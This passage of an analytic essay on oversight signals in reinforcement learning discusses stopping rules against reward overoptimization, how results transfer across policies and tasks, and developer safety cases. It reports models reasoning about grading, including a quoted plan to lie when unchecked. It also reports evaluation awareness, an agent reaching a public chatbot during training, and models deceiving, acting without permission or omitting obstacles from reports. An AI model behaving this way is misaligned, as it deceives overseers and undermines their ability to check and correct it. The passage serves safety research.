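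The rest of the margin covers uncertainty about where the peak lies. Gao and colleagues' formulas give a way to estimate what stopping early would cost. Let x be the distance at which training stops, as a fraction of the distance to the peak (distance here is the square root of the KL divergence). Substituting the peak into each formula shows that the share of the peak gain that remains is x(1 − log x) for RL and x(2 − x) for best-of-n, whatever the coefficients:

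| Distance, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain kept, RL | Gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 98% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% | 75% |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 61% | 0% |

Stopping at 80% of the distance to the peak loses almost none of the gain. Under RL, stopping at half the distance loses 15% of the gain, while going to twice the distance loses 39%, so it is better to stop too early than too late. Suppose the true peak is equally likely to be at half or twice the estimated distance. Stopping at the estimate then keeps 73% of the gain on average, while stopping at two thirds of it keeps 82%. Without a KL penalty, distance grows roughly in proportion to training steps, so two thirds of the estimated distance takes about two thirds of the steps.

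Two thirds is only an illustration. The formulas describe reward models, and in some runs against AI judges the reference scores dropped much more suddenly. A developer who has located the peak on several tasks with answer keys can choose a better stopping point by looking at how much the peaks vary. If they are at distances of 4, 5 and 8, the developer has little reason to expect accuracy on an untested task to keep rising past 4, and some reason to stop before then. Neither method is a safeguard if the judge also approves outputs, because the judge's false-positive rate may exceed the limit well before the policy's accuracy peaks.

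Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues for wide margins by comparing AI development to a car approaching a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may work less well than expected. The essay is about slowing AI development as a whole. A single training run is easier to reverse because the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but that can't undo what the policy did outside the training environment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. If a policy can take such actions, the margin should reflect the harm it could do before anyone notices, and lost accuracy is a minor concern by comparison.

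### Stronger policies and other tasks

A pass applies only to the policy that was tested. The experiments that kept the judge fixed found no consistent increase in damage as policy size increased, up to 32 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect a result to hold after a modest change in policy size. But Wang's judges did worse on the larger policy's answers, and Kenton and colleagues' much stronger policy found exploits that Wang's small policies apparently never found.

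Developers who monitor frontier models are cautious about how much degradation to accept. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that the evidence used to justify confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Newer models don't always behave better. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without asking the user's permission. In July 2026, OpenAI also described an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the existing evaluations had missed.

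A tester can decide with little work whether a new policy needs a full retest. The tester gives the old and new policies the same prompts, labels a sample of each policy's outputs and compares the judge's error rates. If the judge is clearly worse on the new policy's outputs, the earlier passing result no longer applies. If the judge does equally well on both, that result still only justifies starting the next run, because the comparison doesn't test the judge under training pressure.

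Safety engineering has a convention that is useful for transfer between tasks. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers argue for a system's safety only within an *operational design domain*, a stated set of conditions around the system. For an oversight signal, the domain would include the subject, the difficulty of the prompts and the length of the outputs. It would also need to include the training algorithm and the amount of pressure, because the judge's surroundings are largely the policy's outputs, which training changes. Long adds that safety arguments usually cover intended use and leave adversarial use aside. An argument about an oversight signal can't do this, because training searches for the judge's errors even if nobody intends it to.

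### Policies that reason about how they are graded

Applying a result from tasks with an answer key to tasks without one assumes that the policy behaves similarly on both. This assumption is doubtful if the policy's behavior depends on whether anyone can check its answers.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of what it calls *metagaming*, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the task as presented. The study covered checkpoints from part of the reasoning model o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The increase also occurred where the reasoning stayed about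 the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

In one example, a model answered a survey in private and then had to give a review board a copy of its answers. Its reasoning included "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", followed by a concern that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions. The choice of test tasks matters because a policy that reasons like this could be honest on mathematics, where an answer key probably exists, and deceptive in an essay, in which case the judge would pass a test on mathematics but fail in use.

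The study gives no evidence that this has happened to a training test. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments in this period, and the overall rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly in the test that the researchers examined most closely. Reasoning about the grader also does not always spoil a test. If it leads the policy to exploit the judge during the run, the reference measure will register this like any other exploitation. The danger is that the policy will behave differently on the outputs that somebody checks.

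Testers can make those outputs harder to recognize by drawing the labeled prompts from the same pool as the training prompts, keeping the format identical, and having experts label a random sample of actual training outputs, including some from tasks without a key. They should be careful about taking reassurance from an absence of metagaming in the model's written reasoning. In one test that involved falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between a late checkpoint and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet say whether the model had adopted better reasons or had stopped writing the old ones down.

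Evaluation awareness is probably a growing problem. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. But OpenAI also found that models that did better in one evaluation tended to do better in real use, even though metagaming affected the scores. This supports using such tests to rank models more than it supports setting an absolute limit, since a false-positive rate of 0.35 in the test might correspond to a different rate in real use.

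### What developers and institutes require

OpenAI has published more than before about the evidence it wants during training, and much of it concerns *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

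The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning, not deployment, several of which concern oversight signals. Under these guidelines, developers should check their training data for faults, adjust graders to penalize attempts to exploit the training environment, and keep graders from seeing the model's chain of thought. They should also track how often models recognize tests and set thresholds that block a run, though the article gives no figures for these. Among other items, thezvi also lists stress tests under worst-case conditions, written dissents, the ability to roll a model back, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

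By November, OpenAI described some of this as current practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and held a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is close to a stopping rule, but OpenAI gives no number for it.

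OpenAI's decisions about two Astra models suggest that judgment still plays a large part. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on deception and on staying within its authorized scope. It released GPT-6.2 Astra even though, according to the system card quoted by thezvi, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The two regressions may well have differed in severity, but an outsider can't tell from these decisions how much decline OpenAI would accept.

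Neither OpenAI nor any common standard seems to have a published numerical limit on how far a training signal may degrade. The existing numbers cover other things, such as response time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These targets limit how long a detected problem can continue, but not how many problems the monitor may miss. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a qualitative general standard, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

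Common standards are at an early stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. In an OpenAI proposal that InfoCom reported on 1 December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't settle how the rules would be enforced, and OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories.

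Without agreed limits, much depends on who assesses the evidence. Westover expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgments and commercial pressure to push those judgments toward approval. Outside assessors may help. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements OpenAI signed with four of them in November 2026. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine, among other things, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight. It will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to omit confidential evidence.

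Assessors could check a claim about a training signal much more easily if the developer wrote down the stopping rule in advance. For a judge that also approves code, the rule might read: "On the hardest fifth of our prompts, the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-positive rate stays below 0.40 at every checkpoint, up to 30 nats of GRPO. If it doesn't, we return to the last checkpoint that passed and don't use the judge for approval." An assessor could dispute the 0.40 but could easily check whether the developer had kept to it.
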